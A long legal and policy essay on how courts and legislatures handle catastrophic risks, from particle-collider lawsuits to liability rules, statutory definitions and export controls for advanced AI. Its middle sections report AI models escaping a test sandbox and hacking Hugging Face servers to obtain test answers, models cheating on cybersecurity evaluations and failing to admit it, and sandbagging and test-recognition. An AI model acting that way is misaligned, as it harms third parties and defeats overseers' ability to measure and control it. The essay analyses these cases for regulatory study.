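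In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii considered whether American agencies' funding of CERN's collider required an environmental impact statement. Federal law requires one before any "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment. Judge Helen Gillmor found that there had been no such action. The United States had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9 per cent, and courts had previously held that 10 per cent was too little. It also had no vote on CERN's council. The claimants had also cited the European precautionary principle, but it had never become part of American law.

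Gillmor therefore had no jurisdiction, and she dismissed the case without deciding whether the collider was safe. She acknowledged that scientists disagreed and that the debate mattered to people other than physicists, but said that Congress's purpose in passing the statute was not to let that debate take place in federal court. By the time she ruled, CERN had sent the first beam around the ring.

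Wagner appealed. A group of physicists, including two Nobel prize winners, told the appeal court that the claimants had wrongly presented the group's earlier submission as support, according to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed the group's brief. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reproduces the ruling. Three judges held that Wagner lacked standing, the right to bring a case, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. They found that Wagner had only a "speculative fear of future harm". They also found that the American government did not control the collider and that the claimants had never properly served CERN with court papers, so a ruling in Wagner's favour would not have affected the collider.

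The last two reasons are hard to answer. The first is more troubling, because a claimant who must show a credible threat at the outset has to win much of the scientific argument before cross-examining the other side's experts.

### The German complaint

A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, chose a more promising defendant by suing Germany, which is a member of CERN and votes on its council. She feared that the collider would make black holes that might destroy the Earth in less than five years. She asked the courts to order the government to seek a limit on the collider's energy, set at a level older machines had already used, at least until somebody had empirically refuted the warning. The administrative courts refused.

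The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010) declined to take up her complaint, but it described the state's duty to protect life in surprisingly strict terms. As in the Kalkar case, the judges said that the graver the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. The chance that a scientific project will cause a disaster of "apocalyptic" size must be practically nil by current scientific knowledge. If scientists are discussing an intelligible route to such a disaster, or experts cannot completely exclude one, the government must take precautions, and it must stop taking part in the activity if it is involved.

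She lost because she had not coherently shown that any danger existed, whereas in the Kalkar case nobody had disputed that radioactivity kills. The judges required her to answer the arguments against her warning, to meet the technical level of the field and to rely on causes that others could check independently. General distrust of the laws of physics was not enough. Part of her case depended on an "atto-quasar" and on "superfluidity", ideas that by her own account nobody had published or even outlined. These requirements applied however large the feared disaster, because otherwise anyone could block any research by inventing a catastrophe.

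The news headline *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) is slightly unfair to the judges. They required the German woman only to explain properly how the atom-smasher might end the world, not to prove that it would.

The judges also refused to settle the scientific dispute themselves. The government had to consider every tenable scientific view, but could then rely on the majority, who thought even the premises of the disaster scenario were impossible. The minority claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. Other European courts reached similar results. The European Court of Human Rights refused to block the 2008 launch, although a complaint about the right to life was still pending, as Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reports. A later German ruling relied on CERN's own safety reports from 2003 and 2008, according to Live Science's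 *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*.

A claimant who feared advanced AI would probably meet the German requirement of a coherent warning, because many experts take loss of control seriously and have published their reasons. But under German law the government weighs competing scientific views, so a claimant relying on the duty to protect life may find it easier to obtain an honest official assessment of the risk than a ban.

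### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

The German government relied on physicists' assurances, and physicists make mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, it gives the probability only if its own argument is sound. The full probability has two terms:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{harm} \mid \text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed})$$

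Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term.

The assumed rate of error is reasonable. An earlier analysis of an American collider used about 30 steps to put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion a year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in its safety case, which treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety even though people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate was below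 one in a trillion a year, so this flaw had not concealed a danger.

Ord and colleagues also calculated how safe the European collider would have to be to stay within a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the total risk of disaster could be at most about $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified so low a figure.

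Nobody had justified a higher figure either, which is the method's weak point. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total in the first example falls to about two in a billion. An engineer's mistake in proving that a bridge will stand does not make the bridge likely to fall. The formula therefore gives a judge good reason not to end a case merely because an expert has offered a tiny probability, but it isn't enough to decide whether to grant the injunction.

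Someone might also object that the formula would forbid dropping a pencil, since no proof that this is harmless can be perfect. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it is just as likely to cause that disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the same objection about AI and replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

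Independent arguments make a safety case less likely to fail. If two safety arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. CERN's 2008 safety case used several such arguments. Any black holes the collider produced should evaporate at once, and if they didn't, the survival of certain dense stars would show that the black holes could not consume the Earth quickly.

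### Judging the people behind a safety claim

Eric Johnson, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, thinks courts can judge a risk that they cannot calculate. Johnson, in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, rejects the idea that they should stay out of such cases, because judges have decided what counts as reasonable care for centuries, usually without numbers. He would have them ask how far they can trust the people who say that the experiment is safe. They would look at five things:

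1. whether the theory behind the safety claim is new or changing quickly;
2. whether the work is complicated enough to hide mistakes;
3. whether the organisation's culture makes people believe good news and ignore warnings;
4. whether the assessors have a stake in the project;
5. whether anyone may have lied or faked results.

CERN does badly on several of these. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but in 2001 two teams showed that CERN's new collider might. CERN's 2003 report relied on the theory that black holes evaporate. A leading physicist questioned that theory in 2004, and CERN commissioned a new safety case, which appeared in 2008. Its assessors worked for CERN or had close ties to it, and one of them, John Ellis, later called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion". Johnson stresses that none of this shows the collider was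 dangerous, and that nobody has suggested dishonesty in the safety work.

His example of hidden error is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would stay inert. It reacted, and the explosion was three times as large as they predicted. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman outside the safety zone.

Johnson also wants judges to remember that scientists benefit more from an experiment than the public does. Four physicists who reviewed the American collider wrote that one of their models left "a comfortable margin of error", and another physicist later calculated that this margin allowed up to a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. The four had other reasons for ruling out the disaster. Still, American regulators often accept no more than a one-in-10,000 chance of a single person's death.

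Johnson asks judges to look for bias and carelessness, as they already do with witnesses. But his factors would count against almost any ambitious experiment. Half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN, which leaves few qualified outsiders to assess its experiments. A safety argument may keep changing because the assessors decided on the answer first, or because they were learning. Johnson says that both sides should be able to win, but he doesn't say how much weight each factor should get. The factors seem better suited to deciding whether to order an independent review than whether to stop an experiment. The collider has run for years without the kind of incident Wagner feared, and an injunction would have delayed the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle physicists had sought for decades.

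### Making someone pay for a catastrophe

Courts rarely stop an activity just because people fear it will cause harm, so most people who would rely on the courts are relying on damages. The objection is that damages come too late to prevent the harm, and no court could compensate anyone for human extinction.

Even smaller disasters can cause more damage than the company responsible can pay for. In his essay for Noema, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. A company worth $50 billion loses no more from a $5 trillion disaster than from a $50 billion one, so its owners have no financial reason to prevent the additional damage.

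Compulsory insurance is a partial answer, because an insurer that will have to pay for an accident can demand precautions beforehand and charge reckless companies more. But insurers base their prices on past losses, and there are none for an unprecedented disaster. When American utilities wanted to build nuclear power stations in the 1950s, private insurers would cover only $60 million per accident. In 1957 Congress added $500 million of public money and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million.

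In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes addressing uninsurable harm through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. A company would pay them after a small accident that could have been a catastrophe. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* says the damages should be calculated so that developers expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

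Suppose an AI agent has a fault with a one-in-a-million chance of doing $10 trillion in damage, for an expected loss of $10 million. It also has a one-in-100 chance of causing a related accident that costs a water company $5 million. If the court adds $1 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer's expected punitive bill is

$$0.01 \times \$1\text{ billion} = \$10\text{ million}$$

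The developer then has a reason to spend up to $10 million more on fixing the fault before release, even though it could never pay for the catastrophe itself.

This is ingenious, but the jury would need the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody knows. If the true chance were one in 1,000, the same calculation would produce an award of $1 trillion, which the developer couldn't pay either. American law is also an obstacle, because the punitive award in the example is 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* notes that existing law also generally requires proof of negligence. Weil would change both rules. By February 2026 his proposal combined strict liability and punitive damages with compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous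 capabilities, according to Harvard College's notice of a talk he gave.

In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability works poorly for a catastrophe unlikely to be preceded by a smaller accident, because there would be no earlier case in which to award the damages. He also does not think liability could make a leading laboratory pay for the harm that follows when its progress pushes rivals to be less careful.

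Standing is a smaller problem for this plan than it was for Wagner, because the water company has clearly been injured, but it remains a serious one for anyone who wants to prevent the first accident. Even a claimant with standing would bear the whole cost of a case that protects everybody. Johnson mentions a proposal to pay such claimants' lawyers from public funds. A government lawyer can often sue on the public's behalf without any personal injury. Florida's attorney-general has done so over ChatGPT, but that case is about unfair practices, so the judge may never have to decide how dangerous the technology is.

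## Can the danger be defined clearly enough to apply?

A court can leave a danger undefined until somebody sues over it, but a legislature that wants to act earlier has to describe the danger in words that officials can apply and companies can obey. Supporters of statutory definitions think drafters can do this even for advanced AI. Advocates of emergency powers and people who would leave the matter to the courts mostly doubt it.

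### How clear a law has to be

American judges hold a law void for vagueness if it gives ordinary people too little notice of what it forbids, or if it gives police and prosecutors so little guidance that they can enforce it against anyone they dislike. In 1971 the Supreme Court struck down a Cincinnati ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and annoy passers-by. Different people find different things annoying, so nobody could tell in advance what was illegal.

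Courts apply the vagueness test more strictly to criminal law than to economic regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged an ordinance that required a licence to sell goods "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Supreme Court upheld it, reasoning that economic rules usually cover a narrow subject and that businesses can look up the law before they act and can often ask the regulator if they are in doubt. Judges also tolerate more vagueness when the penalty is civil.

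*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is closer to the problem of AI. A federal law imposed at least 15 years in prison on people caught with a gun after three violent felonies, and it counted as violent any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime, estimate how dangerous it was, and decide whether that was dangerous enough. The Supreme Court struck the clause down because nothing in the law guided those judgments. It added that juries can apply words like "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

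Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the law must be foreseeable, meaning that people can predict the legal consequences of their actions to a reasonable degree, with a lawyer's help if necessary. The European Court of Human Rights accepts that many laws are unavoidably vague, and it expects more of professionals. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling medicines without being a pharmacist complained that French law did not make clear whether products such as vitamin C were medicines. He lost, partly because a person in his trade should have taken advice and realised that he might be prosecuted.

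A British court cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness, but it can declare the Act incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. Parliament then decides whether to change the Act.

### Three test cases

Applying several definitions to the same facts is the easiest way to compare them. One real incident and two invented ones will do.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which the company never meant to release, could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI (2026), staff had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had isolated the test from the internet. The models tried to find the answers to the test by breaking into outside systems. From 8 July they got past the barrier to the internet and found other people's login details exposed online. Between 11 and 13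 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, gained administrator-level control of some of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. A technical report by OpenAI describes a missed warning on 27 June. An alert that day led staff to earlier unexpected activity in the same kind of test, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

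The second case is hypothetical. Over one year, twenty criminal gangs rent the same model and tell it to make money. Without further supervision, it sends false invoices to large companies and impersonates their suppliers by phone. Each gang takes $100 million, for a total of $2 billion. The victims' employees make the payments, so the model never breaks into a computer.

In the other invented case, nothing goes wrong on any particular day. Over ten years, a country's banks, power companies and ministries hand more and more decisions to AI agents. The people who could check those decisions retire, and the agents' records become too long and cryptic for anyone else to follow. Eventually nobody knows whether the agents are still doing what their owners want, and nobody can switch them off without stopping wages and electricity. Government research already covers some of this. *Loss of Oversight*,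 by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (May 2026), drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how auditing, monitoring and investigating AI may become harder.

| Definition | Hugging Face incident | Twenty frauds | Slow loss of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: catastrophic risk | No, the damage was too small | No, unless they are a "single incident" | No, there is no incident |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | Arguable, but the Act exempts prototypes | Doubtful: "specific", "significant" | Probably: "society as a whole" |
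| New clause 12: AI emergency | No, it excludes models still in testing | No, there is no "compromise" of a network | Probably not: "operational compromise" |
| UK superintelligence bill | Precursor skill (hacking) | Precursor skill (acquiring money) | Possibly a superintelligence: "displace" |
| S. 5493 | Precursor characteristic (hacking) | Unclear: "could lead to" | Unclear: "disempower" |

### Definitions based on damage

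The Hugging Face incident was not itself a catastrophe under California's SB 53, since OpenAI's account mentions no injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in losses. But SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, so a developer also has to consider what similar models might do elsewhere. Before July, a lawyer could have argued that an escape of this kind was too unlikely to be "foreseeable", which would be much harder to argue now. If the prototype was below the compute threshold, as McCandlish's criticism of SB 53 implies, the statute would not treat it as a frontier model and the definition would not apply to it.

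The models' conduct fits two of the routes to catastrophe in SB 53, because they carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control. OpenAI might reply that it had "meaningful human oversight" because staff had designed the test and looked into an alert. This reply is weak because nobody at the company knew about the attack while it was happening.

A similar case at Anthropic is harder to classify. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its models had compromised three organisations. The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests with it. A model that uses access it was given by mistake has not obviously "evaded" anyone's control, although the harm to the victims is the same. If that harm were large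 enough, SB 53 would have to cover the case as an unsupervised cyberattack.

The twenty frauds meet every part of SB 53's definition except the requirement that the damage come from a "single incident". The statute counts theft by false pretences, the model acted without supervision, and the total loss is twice the required amount. A prosecutor might argue that one model using one technique amounts to one incident. Insurers and property owners disputed a similar question after the 2001 attacks on the World Trade Center, because the policies paid up to a limit for each "occurrence". American courts treated the two plane crashes as one occurrence under policies that defined the word and as two under some policies that did not. The prosecutor would probably lose, because the frauds involved twenty gangs and twenty victims and were spread over a year.

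In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. If an AI system had done this without supervision, the theft would have counted as a catastrophe under SB 53, although it put nobody in physical danger. Oddly, the twenty frauds do not count as one, even though they cost more.

A legislature could fix this by adding up all the losses that one model causes in a year. But a model with 500 million users would reach $1 billion at an average loss of only $2 per user, much of it from petty scams that criminals would have committed anyway. The House bill on AI kill switches instead uses smaller figures. Its possible triggers include conduct that causes at least ten deaths or at least $100 million in economic damage, according to a news report published by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Each of the twenty frauds would qualify separately. But if each gang took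 $99 million, none of the frauds would qualify, even though the total would be almost $2 billion.

New clause 12, the British proposal for an emergency shutdown power, covers damage to networks and the likely effects of that damage. It would not have applied to the frauds, because the computers worked as they should, or to the Hugging Face incident, because it did not cover models still in testing. Even for a released model, the minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the intrusion posed a catastrophic risk.

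To cover the slow loss of oversight, the minister would have to argue that there is an "operational compromise" when a network works but nobody understands it. Most judges would probably read "compromise" as requiring some kind of fault.

Clause 12 could also cover ordinary accidents, because the AI system need only have "contributed" to the compromise. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals, airlines and banks. Many programmers now write code with AI. If one of them had used a model to draft a similar update, the minister could perhaps have ordered the model shut down, even though this would not have repaired the computers.

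### A definition that leaves the judgement to officials

The EU's definition of systemic risk is the only one of the five that probably covers the slow loss of oversight. It includes reasonably foreseeable harm to "society as a whole" and doesn't require a single event. The drafters also had in mind harm that spreads from a developer through the companies that use its models. But it is hard to tell which model poses the risk. If forty banks each hand over a few decisions to AI models, every developer can say its own model did little and the banks made the choice.

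The frauds are a harder case for the EU definition. The risk must be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, so the developer would argue that older and smaller models can also write false invoices. The Commission could answer that only an advanced model can deceive a large company for weeks without help. The two sides would then dispute whether the impact on the EU market was "significant". If all the victims were European, the $2 billion would matter a great deal to the twenty companies but would be about 0.01% of the EU's annual output.

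The Hugging Face incident is a good example of systemic risk in most respects. Many European companies download models from the site, so an intruder who tampered with those models could harm thousands of businesses at once. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. The rules therefore did not cover the prototype behind most of the attack, however dangerous it was. The Act would cover GPT-5.6 Sol only once OpenAI had put it on the EU market.

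The definition could also cover changes that few people would call dangers to the public. A risk can meet it by having a significant impact on the market due to a model's "reach", and the Act does not specify what kind of harm must follow in that case. A popular model that put half of Europe's translators out of work might qualify. Companies have to guess how the Commission will interpret this, though the uncertainty is less alarming when the immediate consequence is a duty to assess and reduce the risk.

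### Definitions based on what a system could do

The two superintelligence bills could apply before losses mounted up. Both would probably treat the Hugging Face models as precursors, because the models could hack without human direction, but it is unclear whether either would treat them as superintelligent. The models got around OpenAI's controls and Hugging Face's defences, but the British bill's test is whether a system could defeat the authorities of the state.

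The verbs in the British definition are broad enough to cover a computer worm, and "displace" raises a separate problem when AI takes over government work gradually. The definition, as Mondaq quotes it, covers displacing authorities "in the exercise of their functions". An AI system that now makes decisions for the Home Office has arguably displaced officials in this sense, even though ministers gave it that role. Whether it is illegal then depends on whether it could also cause serious damage to national security. Nobody may be able to tell, because the worry about such a system is that people lose oversight of it.

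The frauds count under the British bill because it treats acquiring money as a precursor skill. They may not count under the American one, whose known list includes hacking and automated AI research. But the American definition also refers to any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and a prosecutor could argue that skill at deceiving people is one.

The American sponsors' definition, quoted by Common Dreams, covers an AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains". This comparison is hard to apply because the result can depend on who draws up the list of domains. A model that beats people in six fields out of ten exceeds them in most. But if the defence divides medicine, one of the other four, into five specialities in which doctors are still better, the model leads in only six fields out of 14, which is less than half.

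Prosecutors could present a company's publicity to a jury as evidence on this point. Axios reported that on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new Astra model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's charter describes such intelligence as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which is close to the sponsors' definition. Executives would presumably stop making such claims once the law took effect, and the public would lose one source of information about what the companies think they have built.

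The sponsors' alternative test, the ability to "disempower humanity", might cover the slow loss of oversight. But if people give power to a system, it is unclear whether that system has the ability to take power. According to the Associated Press report that Boston 25 News published, the system must be able to "plan and execute" the disempowerment, and the agents in the invented case planned nothing.

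These uncertainties matter more for S. 5493 than for SB 53 because its penalties are harsher. SB 53 imposes civil fines on a few wealthy companies with lawyers, so an American court would probably apply the lenient test from *Flipside*. S. 5493 carries up to 20 years in prison. Its phrase "could lead to" requires a jury to imagine a future machine and estimate how much a present ability brings it closer. The Supreme Court rejected a similar exercise in *Johnson*, although here the jury would have a real model to examine. A defendant whose model plainly hacks computers also could not defeat the charge by showing that the words are vague when applied to other people.

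The same legislation is precise where its drafters had something to count. The House version, H.R. 10538, would pause work on any system trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations, and the head of the new department would adjust the figure every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). An engineer can therefore check whether the pause applies to her model before she starts training it, but the permanent ban gives her no comparable test.

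In Europe the *Cantoni* reasoning would help the government, because AI developers are professionals who can pay for legal advice. But Cantoni's lawyer could have looked up earlier French cases on similar products, while a lawyer advising an AI laboratory in London would find no cases on what it means to render the police ineffective.

### Why a capability is hard to measure

A definition based on ability needs an accurate test of that ability. Suppose the official hacking test has 100 exercises, and two equally good models each solve 4 per cent of such exercises on average. Their scores will differ by four or more exercises about one time in five, purely by chance. An improvement from two exercises to six, which a British court might treat as material, could therefore be luck. Testers can reduce this error by adding exercises, but that doesn't reduce other errors.

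AI models sometimes cheat on tests. The UK's AI Security Institute put five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five broke the rules at least some of the time (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026). Some looked up answers online or probed the testing software. When asked, the models identified their own wrongdoing less than half the time. Stronger models did not cheat more often than weaker ones, so an official could not correct the scores simply by adjusting for ability.

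Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, but models may also do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report says a model could sandbag a test of dangerous abilities because a person told it to or because it chose to. One possible motive is to improve the model's chances of release.

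Suppose the law bans models that can solve at least 50 of the 100 exercises. A model that solves 45 and cheats on another 10 would score 55 and be banned. A model that can solve 60 but deliberately fails 15 of them would score 45 and stay on the market, even though it is more capable than the first.

A model can sandbag selectively only if it can detect signs of a test, and some models now can. Kumari reports that Anthropic found its models recognised an evaluation in some scenarios and changed their behaviour. The company thinks they may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. These findings don't show that any model hid an ability, but good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if the model can tell when it is being tested. This is a particular problem for definitions that refer to evading control or resisting shutdown.

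The wording of the law can make this worse. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes the American bill as covering a system that "displays" a precursor trait. A model that hides an ability from its testers has arguably not displayed it. Changing "displays" to "has" would close that gap, but prosecutors would then have to prove that a model has an ability nobody has seen.

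It is also becoming harder for officials to learn from a model's conduct after release what they missed beforehand. Developers typically use one AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people catch an agent doing something undesirable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. To apply SB 53's phrase "meaningful human oversight", someone would need to be able to determine after an attack how much oversight there had been.

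The tests that these definitions need can themselves cause harm, as the Hugging Face incident shows. OpenAI had to remove safeguards to find out what the models could do, and the models then attacked another company to get a better score. A score obtained with stolen answers would not have shown whether they could solve the exercises, although the theft was strong evidence that they could hack. A law that makes companies measure dangerous abilities thoroughly will lead to more tests like this one, so it should also set security requirements for them.

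Clause 12 largely avoids the problem of testing abilities because it applies only after a network has failed, when officials can examine the damage. Its supporters accept that, as a result, the minister can do nothing before then.

### Whether practice can fill in the words

Lawyers used to statutes may find these objections excessive, since people often go to prison under vague laws. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), businessmen convicted of conspiring to restrain trade complained that the crime depended on whether a jury thought the restraint went too far. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes answered that the law is full of cases in which a man's fate depends on his judging some matter of degree correctly.

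Since 1974, British employers have had to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and failing to do so is a crime. The phrase seems vague on its own, but the Court of Appeal had already explained similar words in a 1949 case about a miner killed by a fall of rock. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, later added figures. It treats a yearly risk of death of one in 1,000 as about the most that any worker should bear, and one in 10,000 as the limit for members of the public. Trade bodies and inspectors have also published thousands of pages of guidance on scaffolding, ladders and dust, so a builder can look up most of what the law requires.

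This is the best answer to the demand for exact definitions, and some of it already applies to AI. The EU's code of practice gives developers a list of systemic risks that the Act lacks. The British draft would let the Home Secretary publish official tests. American regulators could give companies advance rulings on particular models, as the tax authorities do for business deals. The judges in *Flipside* counted a company's chance to ask what a rule means as one reason to tolerate vague wording.

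The phrase "reasonably practicable" became clear because the same accidents kept happening. Roofs fell in coal mines year after year, and people learned more about props from each inquest and lawsuit. No court has yet ruled on the meaning of "foreseeable and material" in SB 53, and the Commission's main powers over general-purpose models date only from August 2026. A case about a model released this year might reach an appeal court in 2029, when few people would still be using anything like it. The judges could settle what a phrase means, but their ruling on the facts might help the next developer very little.

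Safety inspectors could also rely on engineers who broadly agreed about what a competent firm would do. AI developers have no such settled practice for assessing the most serious risks, so a court trying to decide what a reasonable laboratory does would mostly have to rely on what a few competitors had chosen to do.

Incident reports are probably the fastest substitute for decided cases. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, METR and the research group Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face incident, and published a chronology detailed enough for a lawyer to test a definition against. If companies had to do this after every incident, officials could publish rulings on real incidents within months, and words such as "evades" and "oversight" would soon have a somewhat settled meaning in hacking cases. A slow loss of oversight would produce no incident to report, so somebody would have to check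 periodically whether people could still follow and stop the systems they relied on. The law would need to specify how often to check and what counts as failing.

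## Who may declare a danger, and on what evidence?

Someone must decide whether the facts fit a law's definition of danger, however clear that definition is. In the cases about lead, benzene and asbestos, a regulator published its evidence and judges spent months or years examining it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used a confidential letter to take two AI models off the market worldwide, and no court ever ruled on whether it had good reason.

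### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic's Fable 5 is a public version of Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities that only selected organisations could use. Fable 5 had extra safeguards to keep ordinary customers from using those abilities. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

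American export rules mostly work through published lists of goods and destinations. Lutnick used a faster tool, an "is informed" letter, in which the department confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. Wilfully exporting without a required licence can lead to 20 years in prison, so the letter works as a ban until the department grants a licence. Officials had often used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

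Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, covers military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela. But Lutnick's order covered every foreign national, including Canadians, and did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

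The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is a better fit. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, such as informing a person that a licence is required. But it applies to technologies that officials have identified through a process that includes public comment, so a challenger could have asked when officials had put Fable through that process.

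The department began easing the controls after two weeks. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on public sale the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Outsiders can't tell from the reported terms whether the danger had passed or the company had simply agreed to cooperate.

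### Whether using a model is an export

When someone in Paris uses Fable, they send a question to a computer in the United States and get an answer back. The model's weights never leave that computer, so the department needed a legal theory under which the customer had still received an export.

One possibility is the "deemed export" rule. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country. But the rule applies only if the company "releases" the technology, and the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The department has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Sharing the finished code of an ordinary program is not a deemed export either, although a skilled programmer can sometimes work out from it how the program was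 written.

The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy many of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review finds the reply weak because reverse engineering finished code is a similar kind of copying, which the rules disregard.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests another theory, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. An answer that explained how to build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. This theory would support controlling dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use, including help with homework, only if Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export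 controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

The day before the letter became public, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal basis was at least plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review, which had the text, calls the legal basis novel and uncertain. Its assessment seems more reliable because the provisions in the letter fit the order so loosely. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also describes the use of export law as unprecedented.

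Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded the export-control statute, among other grounds, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after the department withdrew the order, so the court did not rule. American courts can sometimes rule on an expired order if the same party is likely to face another one that would end before a court could decide the case, but only if someone continues the suit.

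### Two accounts of one bypass

The government acted after Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had no obvious reason to invent a problem.

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, gave the government's side. He said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused because it put its product ahead of safety. A senior White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us".

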